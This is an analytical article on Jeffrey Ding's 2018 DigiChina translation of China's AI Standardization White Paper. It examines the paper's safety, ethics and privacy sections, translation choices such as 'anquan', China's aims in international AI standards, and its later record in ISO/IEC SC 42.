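# Jeffrey Ding's Work with DigiChina on China's AI Standards White Paper

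## China's AI standards effort and the DigiChina translation

DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese documents on technology policy, was in 2018 part of New America, a think tank in Washington. On 20 June that year it published two pieces on China's plans for artificial intelligence (AI) standards. In *Translation*, Jeffrey Ding (2018) translated two sections of China's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization into English. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) explains why the Chinese government wanted to help write the world's AI standards, drawing on the rest of the white paper and on an international meeting in Beijing that April.

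By June, the white paper had been out for five months, and a few English-language reports had noted it. The June pieces provided a translation of its passages on safety, ethics and privacy, along with a political analysis. Matthew Clifford recommended the analysis in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, the week it came out. He called China's bid to set global AI standards one of the most important and least discussed parts of its AI strategy, though he conceded that few topics were less sexy.

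### What a standard is, and when it binds

A technical standard is a published specification or guideline for a product, a process or a way of running an organisation. *Consumers and Standards*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), formally defines it as a document for common and repeated use, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. ISO is a network of national standards bodies, with one member per country. Standards are voluntary unless a regulator writes them into a rule, and then they are compulsory only in that regulator's jurisdiction. Albania and Malaysia, for example, require toy makers to meet toy safety standards.

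A country's standards body can write a national standard through a committee of interested parties, or adopt one from abroad. For an international standard, the experts who draft it must first agree on the text, and then member countries must approve it by vote. This process takes about three years on average. A national body may offer its own standard as the basis for an international one, and under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their regulations on international standards as far as possible. If a country gets its wording into an ISO standard, that wording may therefore appear in other countries' rules.

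China labels its national standards by their formal force: GB for mandatory, GB/T for voluntary and GB/Z for guidance only. These labels can mislead foreign readers because, as Ding and colleagues explain, Chinese standards with a policy purpose work more like regulation. A law states a duty in general terms, a standard fills in the details, and the authorities can have companies audited against those details even if the standard isn't binding. Ding and colleagues don't describe an actual audit, so this claim rests on their general knowledge of the system. As an example of what such standards cover, they cite one on personal information security, which is meant to give users more control over how companies handle their data.

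### The plan and the institutions

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP). Its best-known goal is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for 2020 included a first set of technical standards for AI. Ding and colleagues counted the Chinese word for "standards" 24 times in the plan, against 26 for "policy". According to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, a February 2018 DigiChina report by Triolo and Goodrich, the Ministry of Science and Technology leads the office that carries out the plan, and 15 other agencies take part.

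Other offices did most of the work on standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes industrial policy for manufacturing, telecoms and electronics. In December 2017 it published a three-year action plan for the AI industry that called for a system of AI standards and ways of evaluating AI products. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is under MIIT, is the main body for Chinese standards in information and communications technology. The law firm Covington describes CESI as China's lead agency in developing international AI standards.

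The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards authority, belongs to a different branch of government. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) places it within the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency under the State Council. China also has committees that write standards for particular fields. The cybersecurity committee, TC260, later became important for generative AI.

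The main international forum for AI standards was SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, a joint committee on information technology run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42, formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, was created in October 2017, three months before the white paper came out. By June 2018 it had 19 countries as full members, including China, the United States, Germany and Russia. A delegation coordinated by CESI presented the white paper at SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing.

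### Who wrote the white paper, and what weight it carries

CESI released the white paper on 24 January 2018, according to Covington, and CSET gives the same date for the copy on CESI's website. Ding, speaking from memory on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), said it came out in March. January is right, because Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization*, an English-language news report on the 98-page document, appeared the day after the release.

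Sources also differ on whose paper it was. DigiChina's editors introduced it as SAC's white paper, and Ding and colleagues wrote that SAC had issued it. CSET lists CESI, an institute under MIIT, as the "compiling unit" that put the text together. It lists the Second Industrial Department of SAC, a national authority outside MIIT, as the "guidance unit" that supervised the work. A department of MIIT had also guided the research that preceded the paper.

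About thirty organisations contributed. Triolo and Goodrich sorted the list of authoring bodies by type, with CESI itself among the research organisations:

| Type of organisation | Number | Members or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research organisations | 3 | CESI and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Universities | 5 | Tsinghua, Peking, Renmin |
| State-owned enterprises | 1 | China Telecom |
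| Private Chinese sector | 18 | Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime, iFlytek |
| Foreign companies | 3 | The Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic |

Companies thus make up most of the list, although the count slightly overstates the group's breadth because Alibaba, its cloud business and its financial affiliate Ant have separate entries. The list also includes IBM and Intel, even though English-language commentary has usually treated the document as a statement of Chinese national strategy.

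The white paper surveys AI technology and the AI industry, proposes a framework for future standards, and lists 23 standards as urgent. It is not itself a standard, a law or a statement by China's leaders. An appendix catalogues about 200 standards that already existed, were in preparation or had only been proposed. The preface, which CSET has translated, describes the paper as "an initial link" between AI technologies, AI industries and standardization, to be revised constantly. It also says that the paper contains a moderate amount of opinion and is meant to share research results with people in the industry. A new edition followed, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021).

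The white paper is good evidence of what standards officials and the companies around them were prepared to say in public in early 2018, because it had official guidance, China's largest technology firms put their names to it, and the country's delegation took it to an international committee. It is much weaker evidence of what any regulator would later require. Ding made a similar point to the Future of Life Institute. Shortly after citing the white paper as a sign of Chinese interest in AI safety, he said that published AI principles in general, including those from Google and Microsoft, have no teeth without enforcement or money for research.

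### DigiChina, Ding and the case for translation

DigiChina grew out of an informal group of scholars and analysts. It published its first work in July 2017, the month China released the AIDP, and produced the first complete English translation of the plan that year. By the time it received a $250,000 grant from an AI ethics initiative of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, it had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organisations. In the grant announcement, coordinating editor Graham Webster argued that global work on AI ethics has to take Chinese policy into account because China develops and deploys so much of the world's AI. The announcement lists the white paper excerpts among the project's first three publications on AI.

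In 2018, Ding was a graduate student at Oxford. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, he introduced himself as the China lead of the Governance of AI Program, a research group within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. In March 2018, the institute had published his first long study of the subject, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which covers the background to China's AI strategy, its components, the country's actual capabilities and the likely consequences. He later called it a descriptive paper and said he wrote it because he was new to the field and had basic questions.

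Ding's ChinAI newsletter, which carries his translations of Chinese writing on AI, was a few months old when the white paper excerpts came out. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes it as a bet that the people who know most about AI in China are Chinese people writing in Chinese. Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, was still publishing it in mid-2026, after more than 360 issues.

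Ding set out his argument for translation most fully in an article that the technology site TechNode republished from the newsletter. He wrote that knowledge flows mainly into China and very little flows out. When DeepMind announces a breakthrough or a prominent American researcher publishes an opinion piece, Chinese outlets translate and analyse it within a day or two. In remarks that The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) reproduced from *MIT Technology Review*, he added that most Chinese researchers can read the English anyway.

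One result, in Ding's view, is that Western observers overrate Chinese AI. His best example is an essay by Li Guofei, who is well regarded among Chinese investors and had interviewed people inside Tencent. Li reported that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property, and that very few of its engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. In the same period, English-language outlets ran headlines saying that Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI.

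Ignorance can also lead readers to underrate what is happening in China. In the newsletter's fourteenth issue, published around the time of the DigiChina pieces, Ding translated an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and told his readers to give up the "fiction" that nobody in China discusses AI ethics. The white paper also helps correct this mistake. It does less to correct the opposite mistake of overrating China, because a text that thirty organisations agreed to publish will seldom contain the sort of awkward detail that Li got from Tencent's staff.

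Ding's two collaborators had longer experience of Chinese technology policy. Paul Triolo edited the translation and co-wrote the analysis. He had spent more than 25 years in the US government, mostly working on China's rise in science and technology, before joining the consultancy Eurasia Group. He was also a fellow at New America. Samm Sacks co-wrote the analysis but is not credited on the translation. A year later, Tai and Webster (2019) gave her title in *DigiChina Digest* as Cybersecurity Policy and China Digital Economy Fellow at New America. The byline of the analysis does not specify what each of the three contributed.

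### What Ding translated, and what he left out

The excerpts are the white paper's sections 3.3, on safety, ethics and privacy, and 3.4, on why AI needs standards. They fill about four pages, judging by the table of contents in CSET's translation. DigiChina's editors presented them as "some of the most interesting parts" without claiming they were typical. Ding left out the chapters on AI technology and industry, the review of standards work in China and elsewhere, the proposed framework and the closing recommendations. He also left out ten accounts of commercial uses, including Alibaba's traffic management and a system for identifying people in crowds for public security.

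Ding and colleagues summarised the framework in their analysis and reproduced its main diagram in English. CSET later published a full translation by the Etcetera Language Group, edited by Ben Murphy. New America (2019) announced that Stanford University would become a partner in DigiChina. According to New America, the project has published new work at Stanford since March 2021 and republished its older work there that October, with any later corrections to be made to the Stanford copies.

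Reading only the excerpts can lead to mistakes, as in an Axios (2019) story on the race for AI rules that relied on both June 2018 pieces. Its reporter wrote that for China, shaping global standards was key to "seizing a new round of technology dominance", and attributed the phrase to the white paper. The wording comes from the June 2018 analysis. The nearest sentence in Ding's translation describes the United States, the European Union and Japan as "trying to seize a new round of science and technology initiative". A similar line in the preface, about a contest for dominance, also refers to the developed nations. If either line is the source, American readers saw a Chinese description of foreign strategy presented as a declaration of Chinese intent.

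The intent was still real, and the preface gives better evidence of it. The preface argues that China and the rest of the world are starting from roughly the same point in AI standards, and that by moving fast China can, in CSET's translation, "seize the commanding heights of standards innovation".

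## What the white paper says about safety, ethics and privacy

DigiChina's *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’* (2018) argues in Section 3.3 that AI can be developed only if the public trusts it to do far more good than harm. That trust depends on safety, which the white paper says requires AI to follow ethical principles that society accepts. It also depends on privacy, because AI development involves recording and analysing more and more personal data. The white paper treats trust, safety and privacy as conditions for the technology's healthy growth, so when it describes a problem, it usually goes on to call for a policy, law or standard that would let development continue.

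### The safety argument

The first concern in the white paper is autonomy. Once someone starts an AI system, it runs, corrects itself and makes decisions without human intervention. Those decisions may have unexpected consequences, and the system's designers and manufacturers may be unable to predict its risks.

The white paper then compares AI with nuclear technology, which cannot threaten public safety without heavy infrastructure. AI needs only computers and the internet. A person with the right skills can build an AI product anywhere, outsiders cannot track a running program, and nobody can precisely control how far or how fast it spreads. The white paper concludes that traditional controls will not work, so regulators must make sure AI meets ethical requirements.

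This comparison works less well for training AI systems than for running finished ones, which takes much less computing power. The Chinese original, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书* (2018), says in a chapter on the AI industry that training deep neural networks takes enormous computing power, mostly from clusters of specialised chips. Such clusters are expensive, and a regulator could in principle monitor them. The conclusion is also shaky, because if anyone can build a dangerous system in private, ethical requirements will mainly reach developers who were willing to follow them anyway.

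The white paper next argues that what an AI system ends up doing depends on its initial settings, and so calls for a guarantee that its design goals match the interests and morals of most humans. It also calls for the system to make "relatively safe decisions" in different environments. This is close to the alignment problem, which is how to make a system's goals match human intentions. But the white paper reads as if the main task were to choose good goals at the start. Alignment researchers also worry that designers cannot specify everything they care about, and that a system may learn a goal in training that its designers didn't intend. The white paper raises neither possibility, proposes no method, and doesn't explain who would decide what "most humans" want.

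The excerpts do not discuss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), systems that deceive their operators or resist correction, or autonomous weapons. The white paper does discuss human-level AI in an earlier chapter, which Ding did not translate, but its safety argument does not draw on that discussion. The chapter distinguishes "weak" AI, which includes every system built so far, from "strong" AI, which would really think and be self-aware. It reports that American private-sector experts and the US government's science and technology council favoured the view that strong AI was at least decades away. The white paper also says that engineers might achieve it within decades by copying the brain's structure.

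The white paper's most direct warning, in section 4.5, is also outside the excerpts. The white paper says that AI systems that directly affect human life and safety may threaten humans, and that such systems need rules and assessment before they are widely used. This call for prior assessment is more concrete than any demand in section 3.3.

Section 3.3's safety argument ends with two proposals. The first is to set out the rights and duties of developers, manufacturers or service providers, and end users. This makes sense given the worry about autonomy, since it is hard to blame a designer for an unforeseeable risk unless the law has already divided responsibility. The white paper does not suggest how to divide it. The second proposal is for China to promote a universal set of regulatory principles and standards, because people in several countries may work on the same technology while their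 governments have different rules and no common agreement on AI.

### Safety or security

The Chinese word for "safety" in these passages is *anquan* (安全), which also means "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from a system's own errors or behaviour, while security usually means protection from hostile people. An English translator usually has to choose between the two meanings, though a Chinese writer doesn't. CSET noted in its translation of a draft Chinese AI law that the translator had made this choice case by case.

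Ding's translation of the Chinese word *anquan* also varies. In the opening paragraph of section 3.3, the public has to trust in AI's "security benefits", but two sentences later AI must follow ethical principles "to ensure safety". CSET uses "safety" in the title of section 3.3 but "security" in the title of section 5.2.6, which covers standards on the same subject.

The choice between "safety" and "security" makes little difference to the argument about autonomy, which involves no attacker, but it matters more in the nuclear comparison. In Ding's translation, the white paper contrasts AI with traditional "public safety" concerns, but CSET translates the same Chinese phrase as "public security" when it appears in the preface. With "safety", the passage seems to be about accidents that nobody can contain, while with "security" it seems to be about people building dangerous tools out of the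 authorities' sight. The second reading fits at least as well, because the white paper stresses how easily a skilled person can work unobserved.

In section 3.4, the white paper uses *anquan* to mean both safety and security. It argues that standards help protect users' *anquan* and gives two examples. One is the trolley problem for self-driving cars, which asks whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. The other is the exposure of users' private information through fingerprints on Apple phones. Most English writers would call the first a safety problem and the second a security or privacy problem.

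Other translations show how broad the word's meaning can be. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* lists bias in training data, which English-speaking researchers would normally discuss under fairness, among data security risks. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* has only "security" in its English title, but CSET's summary describes the subject as "AI security and safety standards". The number of references to "AI safety" in translated Chinese documents therefore depends partly on translators' choices.

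### Two ethical principles or four

Ding and colleagues wrote in their June 2018 analysis that the white paper contains four key ethical principles: human interests, liability, transparency, and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". In the white paper itself, only human interests and liability are main principles. The other two fall under liability. Transparency applies to the development of technology, and consistency of rights and responsibilities applies to its use.

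This changes the purpose of transparency. The white paper wants people to know how and why a system makes a decision, and stresses that this is crucial for assigning liability. When transparency is listed as one of four equal principles, it looks instead like something that people affected by AI deserve for its own sake.

Under the white paper's principle of human interests, the ultimate goal of AI is human welfare. The white paper connects this with respect for human rights, the greatest benefit to people and the natural environment, and lower technological risk. It also warns against biased decisions, such as in university admissions. If a university trains an algorithm on past admissions decisions that discriminated by gender, the algorithm may make the discrimination worse with each round.

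The white paper doesn't explain how the bias would grow, but it could happen if a university used a cutoff to turn predictions into decisions. Suppose the university used to admit 60% of the men and 40% of the women with a certain level of qualifications. An algorithm that learns from those decisions will predict a 60% chance of admission for these men and 40% for these women. If the university then admits everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it will take all of these men and none of these women, and the next algorithm will learn from that result. An algorithm that reproduced the old admission rates would leave the gap unchanged, so the damage depends partly on how the university uses the predictions.

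The white paper returns to bias when it discusses transparency. It calls for openness about where data comes from and warns that even a data set that seems to have no problems can contain hidden prejudice. It also says developers should watch for dangers that arise when several AI systems work together. It does not define fairness or say who should test for it.

The principle of consistency of rights and responsibilities is meant to settle how much companies must reveal. Companies should keep proper records of necessary business data, and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their commercial applications. In return, they may use intellectual property rights or trade secrecy to protect their "core parameters". In a neural network, however, the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) largely determine each output, so an explanation of why the system rejected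 an applicant may depend on the parameters that the company is allowed to keep secret.

A regulator could inspect the parameters in confidence, which would fit the white paper's call for supervision, but the rejected applicant would still learn nothing. The white paper does not choose between these kinds of transparency, and it says AI companies have not yet balanced transparency against trade secrets. Although its contributors were mostly companies, it also states fairly bluntly that neither business nor government has fully put the principle into practice, mainly because engineers and design teams tend to ignore ethics.

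Even a company with no secrets would struggle to explain its system. The technical chapter that Ding left out describes deep learning as a method that gives up interpretability for effective results. Later, the white paper suggests making AI less of a "black box" through standard descriptions of a system's framework and components. These might show what each component does, but they would not explain why a particular applicant was turned down.

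### Privacy when AI can infer what people withhold

The white paper says that existing privacy rules distinguish between personal information collected with a user's explicit consent and information collected without it. It argues that this works only if users know roughly what they are agreeing to reveal. AI undermines the arrangement because it can derive private facts from public data, and facts about friends, relatives and colleagues from one person's data, without the consent of the people those facts concern.

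The white paper proposes four remedies for privacy problems. Laws and standards should regulate the collection and use of data directly, since consent is not enough. Designers and developers should have practical procedures for protecting privacy in different settings. Regulators should control the use of AI to infer more than people agreed to disclose. Governments should encourage new technology for managing personal data, including an "algorithmic agent" that would act for an individual online and in the physical world.

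Such an agent would set different permissions for different situations and keep track of what its owner had agreed or refused to share. It might, for example, let a hospital see a patient's test results but refuse the same request from an advertiser. The white paper's survey of foreign standards work lists a similar project, P7006, on AI agents for personal data, run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering body. The agent would control only what its owner shares, so the rules on inference would have to stop companies from working out the same facts from public records or a friend's account.

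The white paper also discusses government use of personal data. It says that large amounts of this data can help government departments understand the people they serve and offer personalised services, but that the risk of departments and individual officials misusing it deserves enough attention. It proposes no specific remedy for this risk. Its call to regulate data collection and use might cover government agencies, but this isn't explicit. Ding and colleagues praised the privacy discussion as thoughtful and "at times frank", but wrote about company practices and left out the warning about officials.

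### The architecture and the list of urgent standards

The proposed architecture has five layers and a sixth category, safety and ethics, which is drawn down the right-hand side because it applies to every layer. The bottom layer is foundations, such as terminology and testing. Above it, in order, are platforms and support, including chips and cloud computing; key technologies, such as machine learning and computer vision; products and services; and applications in fields such as medicine and transport.

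The diagram gives safety and ethics a prominent place, but CESI's white paper acknowledges that few standards at the time dealt with the safety of AI itself. Most existing work covered particular uses, such as biometrics and self-driving cars, or supporting matters such as data security and privacy. The white paper proposes research on risks, ethical design and safety assessment, with requirements and tests for algorithms, products and systems.

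Hardly any of this appears among the standards the white paper lists as urgent. Ding and colleagues reported 23 urgent standards, but the table in the Chinese original has 31 numbered entries, all still at the planning stage. They may have overlooked the last of the table's three pages, since the second ends at number 23.

| Category | Number of urgent standards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 3 | Terminology, reference architecture |
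| Platforms and support | 6 | AI platforms, chip performance |
| Key technologies | 17 | Speech systems, computer vision, virtual reality |
| Products | 1 | Customer service robots |
| Applications and services | 3 | Smart homes, medical imaging |
| *Anquan* | 1 | Security situational awareness |

Only one of the 31 entries is filed under *anquan*. It concerns "situational awareness", a cybersecurity term for monitoring systems to detect threats. Another entry, filed under virtual reality, is a safety test for headsets. None of the titles mentions ethics, bias or privacy. Eight concern speech technology, including a guide to evaluating smart speakers.

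Another entry, on representing and compressing neural networks, may look like a privacy standard to readers of the June analysis. Ding and colleagues described a passage on this subject as a proposal to preserve privacy while allowing data to move between platforms. In the Chinese text, the stated aim is to keep users' data from being tied to one platform and to protect their rights over it, which is closer to a rule on switching suppliers than to one on confidentiality.

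The longer catalogue in the appendix has a similar balance. Ten of its 200 entries are under *anquan*: six on the internet of things, two on cloud services, one on biometric login, and the situational awareness standard again. Only two entries in the catalogue carry the GB label for mandatory standards. One covers industrial robots and the other covers industrial trucks, but its title excludes driverless trucks.

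The white paper lists few safety standards, but this does not prove that its concern for safety was insincere. It recommends starting with standards that are urgently needed or technically mature, and safety tests are hard to write before people agree on terms and measurements. It also warns that ethics and safety standards tend to lag behind technology. Still, the list is better evidence of the white paper's immediate priorities than section 3.3 is.

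### What the excerpts left out

Section 3.3 takes up less than four of the main text's 60 pages, so readers who saw only the excerpts could easily overestimate how much of the white paper was about ethics. They would also have missed how AI was expected to help the state. The preface, in CSET's translation, says AI can help "promptly grasp changes in collective consciousness and psychology" and improve "social governance", a Chinese policy term for managing society and keeping order. It mentions this as a benefit, alongside better medical care and public services.

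In a later chapter, the white paper says that video systems can already detect faces, fights and gatherings, and that users have too much footage for humans to search. Two of the standards it lists as urgent would support this kind of work: a format for exchanging surveillance video data and technical requirements for identifying people in images and video. Section 3.3 warns about officials misusing personal data, but the white paper accepts extensive monitoring by the state and doesn't explain where proper use ends.

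The preface's ambition to "seize the commanding heights" also seems milder in the excerpts, partly because of the translation. Section 3.4 repeats a sentence from the preface in which standards are the *zhigaodian* (制高点) of industrial competition. CSET translates this word as "commanding heights", a military image, while Ding translates it as "a key point".

The opposite happened with the line in the Axios story. Ding's translation uses "initiative" for the Chinese word *zhudaoquan* (主导权), which can also mean "dominance", the word Ding and colleagues used in their analysis. The phrase Axios quoted is therefore almost certainly a second translation of the sentence about China's competitors.

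## The June 2018 analysis of China's aims and how its claims held up

In their June 2018 analysis, Ding and colleagues explained why the Chinese government wanted to write AI standards and predicted what might happen if it gained influence over international standards. Readers can check the explanation against the white paper and the AIDP. The predictions took longer to test, and Ding revised part of the argument in 2021.

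### Why China wanted to write AI standards

Some of the motives were economic. Ding and colleagues thought the government hoped to get more value out of AI through common formats, which let organisations pool data and connect their systems. Section 3.4 of the white paper supports this, although its argument is more defensive. In Ding's translation, "industry giants" were using open-source algorithms and tied interfaces to build ecosystems around their own deep learning frameworks, which made it hard for users to move their data. Common standards were meant to prevent monopolies and lock-in. Section 3.4 doesn't name the giants, but most of the frameworks CESI lists in an earlier chapter, such as TensorFlow, were American, and only Baidu's PaddlePaddle was Chinese.

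Patents offered another way to profit. A standard for a technology such as 5G includes patented inventions, and companies that build equipment to the standard pay royalties to the patents' owners. Ding and colleagues linked this to the AIDP's target of an internationally competitive AI industry by 2020. They also quoted a popular Chinese saying that ranks companies that write standards first, those that develop technology second, and those that only make products last. But the passage they quoted from the AIDP doesn't mention royalties, and neither does section 3.4, which connects standards only with competitiveness in general. The royalty motive is therefore an inference from telecoms. It fits AI standards that might contain patented methods, such as a format for compressing neural networks, but not a list of agreed terms.

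Section 3.4 also admits that China lagged well behind developed countries in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. China could still hope to write the world's AI standards because, as Mattlin, Sinkkonen and Zhu explain in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, a journal article on China's AI standards strategy, latecomers have a better chance in emerging technologies, where nobody has yet settled the global rules.

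Public trust was a further motive. Ding and colleagues argued that agreed tests for facial recognition systems or service robots could prevent accidents that turn people against a technology, and they connected this with the AIDP's concern for social stability. Ding's translation of Section 3.4 says products need uniform specifications "if the quality of the products is low", but CESI's Chinese original says outright that the quality of facial recognition systems, smart speakers and service robots on the market was uneven.

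Finally, Chinese officials wanted a "right to speak" (话语权), meaning influence over how an issue is framed and how its rules are written. According to Ding and colleagues, the officials had long felt that China was absent when others wrote the rules of the global internet, and did not want this to happen again with AI. Section 3.4 doesn't mention this grievance. However, the white paper's closing recommendations, which Ding left out of the excerpts, call for companies, universities and research institutes to join international standards work and so raise China's right to speak. A Chinese article on the Beijing meeting used the same term in describing CESI's effort to win a convener's post.

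### The "dominance" quotation

The analysis supports its account of Chinese ambition with a phrase about "technology dominance" that doesn't fit that account. Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules* later repeated the phrase as China's own aim.

The matching sentence in the white paper is about China's competitors. CESI bases it on an American research plan, the European Union's Human Brain Project and a Japanese programme, and turns to China only in the next paragraph. So the subject was already wrong in the June 2018 analysis, before any journalist saw it, although Ding's own translation, published the same day, has the right one.

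Ding and colleagues may have reasoned that CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) described the goal of China's rivals in order to recommend it to China. This is a fair reading of the white paper as a whole. Its closing chapter calls AI standards important for getting Chinese industry ahead in global competition, which would have supported the claim about Chinese intent just as well as the preface does. The sentence Ding and colleagues quoted supports a different claim, that Chinese officials believed everyone else was already competing.

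Axios also exaggerated China's gains in Beijing, reporting that the Chinese delegation won "plum spots on planning groups", although the analysis names only one such post.

### The Beijing meeting

SC 42 planned its first meeting for 18–20 April 2018. Sun Wenlong, a vice president of CESI, led a large Chinese delegation that included Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek and several universities. The meeting set up a working group on foundational standards and three study groups, on computational approaches, trustworthiness, and use cases. Liu Yuli, a CESI official, became convener of the study group on computational approaches. Chinese representatives proposed work on neural network representation, model compression and "knowledge maps", which store facts as links between things.

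Before the meeting, countries had competed for a bigger prize, the committee's secretariat. A secretariat guides a committee's work, and its role matters more because such committees often lack staff and expertise. People familiar with the process told Ding and colleagues that the contest was heated. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) won. China hosted the first meeting and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became chair, which the analysis called "a consolation of sorts". ISO still lists ANSI as the secretariat, with Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

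Ding and colleagues nevertheless called the meeting a major win for China's standards bodies. They were most interested in a sign that SC 42 would deal with social questions such as algorithmic bias, because a broad remit and a strong early role might let Chinese participants influence ethical norms. But the remit predated the Beijing meeting. Three months earlier, CESI had reported that SC 42 would cover "societal concerns", along with foundational standards, computational methods and trustworthiness. Member countries had already approved SC 42's first two projects, on AI terminology and on a framework for systems that use machine learning. China may have argued for the broad remit earlier, but Ding and colleagues give no evidence that it did.

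### The warning about civil society

Ding and colleagues warned that Chinese success could shift AI policy towards "government-driven technical organizations" and weaken the independent groups that inform debate in North America and Europe. As evidence, they noted that most of the white paper's contributors were companies and none was a major civil society group comparable to the AI Now Institute or the Partnership on AI, which were leading similar discussions in the United States.

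The list supports part of this, since it shows that Chinese officials consulted companies and universities and left out outside critics. It is weaker evidence of a closed national effort, because the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic took part. The pattern was much the same seven years later. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia took part when SAC/SC42, China's domestic counterpart to SC 42, met in December 2025, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

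It is harder to tell whether Chinese influence pushes civil society groups out of international committees, because they may never have had much of a place in them. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) cite an estimate that a company may pay more than $300,000 a year to keep one engineer active in standards committees. They conclude that cost largely restricts serious participation to big corporations, and they want the US government to pay for civil society groups to attend. If they are right about cost, civil society groups would be scarce in SC 42 even if China had stayed away.

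The American comparison is also less clear than the analysis suggests. Ding and colleagues cite the Obama administration's research plan as an example of broader engagement, but the plan defines the AI community as users, industry, academia and government, and doesn't name civil society either. They warn of a real gap in who writes standards, but nobody has shown that China caused it.

### Ding's reassessment in 2021

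Ding returned to the subject in an essay for de La Bruyère, Kania and colleagues' *Navigating China's Growing Digital Influence* (2021), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*. He kept the 2018 account of China's motives and, in a footnote, quoted its passage on the right to speak. He revised the reasoning that led from China's ambitions to its influence.

He began with evidence that China's role in standards bodies was growing. Chinese submissions to ISO and IEC had been rising by 20% a year. The number of committee and subcommittee secretariats held by Chinese representatives had grown by about 70% over a decade. In 2019 Chinese organisations sent the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, 830 technical documents on wired communications, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined.

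Ding then explained why such counts mislead. Many Chinese provinces and cities pay companies according to how many proposals they submit, and some participants split one proposal into several. Committees reject a high proportion of these proposals before the later stages of drafting. Leadership posts are also a poor measure, because there was no systematic evidence that groups with Chinese leaders were more likely to accept Chinese proposals. Some leaders favour their compatriots, while others try to keep politics out. China still held fewer chair and vice-chair posts than the United States or Germany.

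On AI, Ding relied on a 2020 master's thesis by Francis Devlin at Peking University. Devlin found "moderate levels" of Chinese representation in the ISO and IEC groups on AI, and thought that the American, European and Australian governments had exaggerated China's influence. A single thesis is weak evidence for a judgement about a whole field, but Devlin examined the AI committees themselves, while most of Ding's other figures cover standards in general.

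He also questioned whether Chinese companies act as a national team. In a case that became public in May 2018, a month before the DigiChina analysis, Lenovo had voted for a 5G standard led by the American company Qualcomm over Huawei's alternative. But Lenovo's founder faced a public backlash in China over the vote and was accused of being unpatriotic, and a company that expects such a reaction may vote differently.

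Ding acknowledged the risks of Chinese participation in setting international standards. Standards can carry political values, and some researchers feared that Chinese proposals for internet architecture would make surveillance easier. Chinese investors in foreign infrastructure sometimes require the host country to accept Chinese standards. But Ding also saw benefits, especially if participation brought China's domestic standards closer to international ones and so made it easier for foreign companies to sell in China.

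Ding advised the US government not to copy China's top-down approach. He called governments "blind giants", a phrase from the economist Paul David, because they have the most power over a technology when they know least about it, and may lock in a poor standard. He recommended that the government instead pay to host standards meetings and support its experts throughout the drafting process. He also wanted it to press for stronger anonymous voting and stricter eligibility rules, which would make it harder for any government to direct its companies' votes, and to leave American companies free to form alliances with Chinese ones. Ding worried that people increasingly discussed standards as a contest between great powers and forgot that their purpose was to find technology that works for everyone. He wrote about this framing in his July 2020 commentary, *Balancing Standards*.

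### China's record in SC 42

By December 2025 there was enough finished work to compare with these expectations. SESEC reported that SAC/SC42 had over 100 experts registered in SC 42. Chinese experts convened two of its five working groups, those on data and on computational approaches, the subject of the study group that Liu Yuli had convened in 2018. They had led six published documents:

| Subject | Year | Type of document |
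|---|---|---|
| Overview of computational approaches for AI systems | 2021 | Technical report |
| Assessing how well machine learning systems classify | 2022 | Technical specification |
| Data quality for analytics and machine learning, part 4 | 2024 | International standard |
| Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | 2024 | International standard |
| Controllability of automated AI systems | 2024 | Technical specification |
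| Overview of machine learning computing devices | 2024 | Technical report |

Only two of the six are full international standards. Technical reports give information without setting requirements, and technical specifications usually cover subjects that are still developing. Five more Chinese-led projects were in progress, including a revision of the 2022 specification and guidance on the risks of generative AI.

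iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue page from spring 2026, lists 45 published standards from the subcommittee. Six of 45 is about 13%, although the two counts are a few months apart and may not treat revisions alike. That is a sizeable share for one country. SC 42 already had 31 participating members in December 2020, according to ISO, so an equal division would give each about 3%. But 13% is far below the 40% of working groups that China convenes, which fits Ding's point that posts and results differ. Chinese influence also took time to show, as none of the six standards SC 42 had published by the end of 2020 is on the Chinese list.

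These figures leave out a good deal, since leading a project doesn't mean writing all of it, and Chinese experts may have changed documents that others led. Ranking China against other members would require the same count for the United States, Germany and the rest.

In 2018, Ding and colleagues expected China's main contributions to concern products, services and applications, because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had so much experience of using AI in business. The six published documents instead deal with data, computing hardware, methods, testing and control, and the five in progress are equally general. China had an opportunity to contribute in the areas they expected, since one of the original study groups covered use cases and applications.

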